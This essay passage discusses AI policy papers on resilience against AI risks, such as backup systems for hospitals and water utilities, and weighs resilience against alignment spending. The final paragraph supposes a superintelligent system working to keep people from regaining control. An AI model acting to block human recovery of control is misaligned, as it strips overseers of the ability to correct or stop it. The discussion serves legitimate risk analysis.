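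In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. Two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

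They argue, in part, that highly capable models will remain widely available. If so, criminals can use another model when one company makes its own safer or keeps it from the public, so *r* is small. A hospital's backup system works equally well whichever model the attackers used. This is a good argument, and people can accept it whether they expect superintelligence within two years or slower change.

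*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. A water company could practice running its pumps without AI for a day, which would cost little and help after any failure.

Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to be part of a broad set of defenses that also includes aligning AI systems with human aims. A government with a limited budget has to divide its money among these defenses, so it needs some idea of which disasters are likely. Backup systems would help a lot against a wave of cyberattacks but much less against a superintelligent system working to keep people from regaining control, because resilience assumes that someone will be able to recover. An official who gives that loss of control a 0.1% chance might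 reasonably spend most of the money on making hospitals and water companies more resilient, while one who gives it 10% should spend much more on preventing it.
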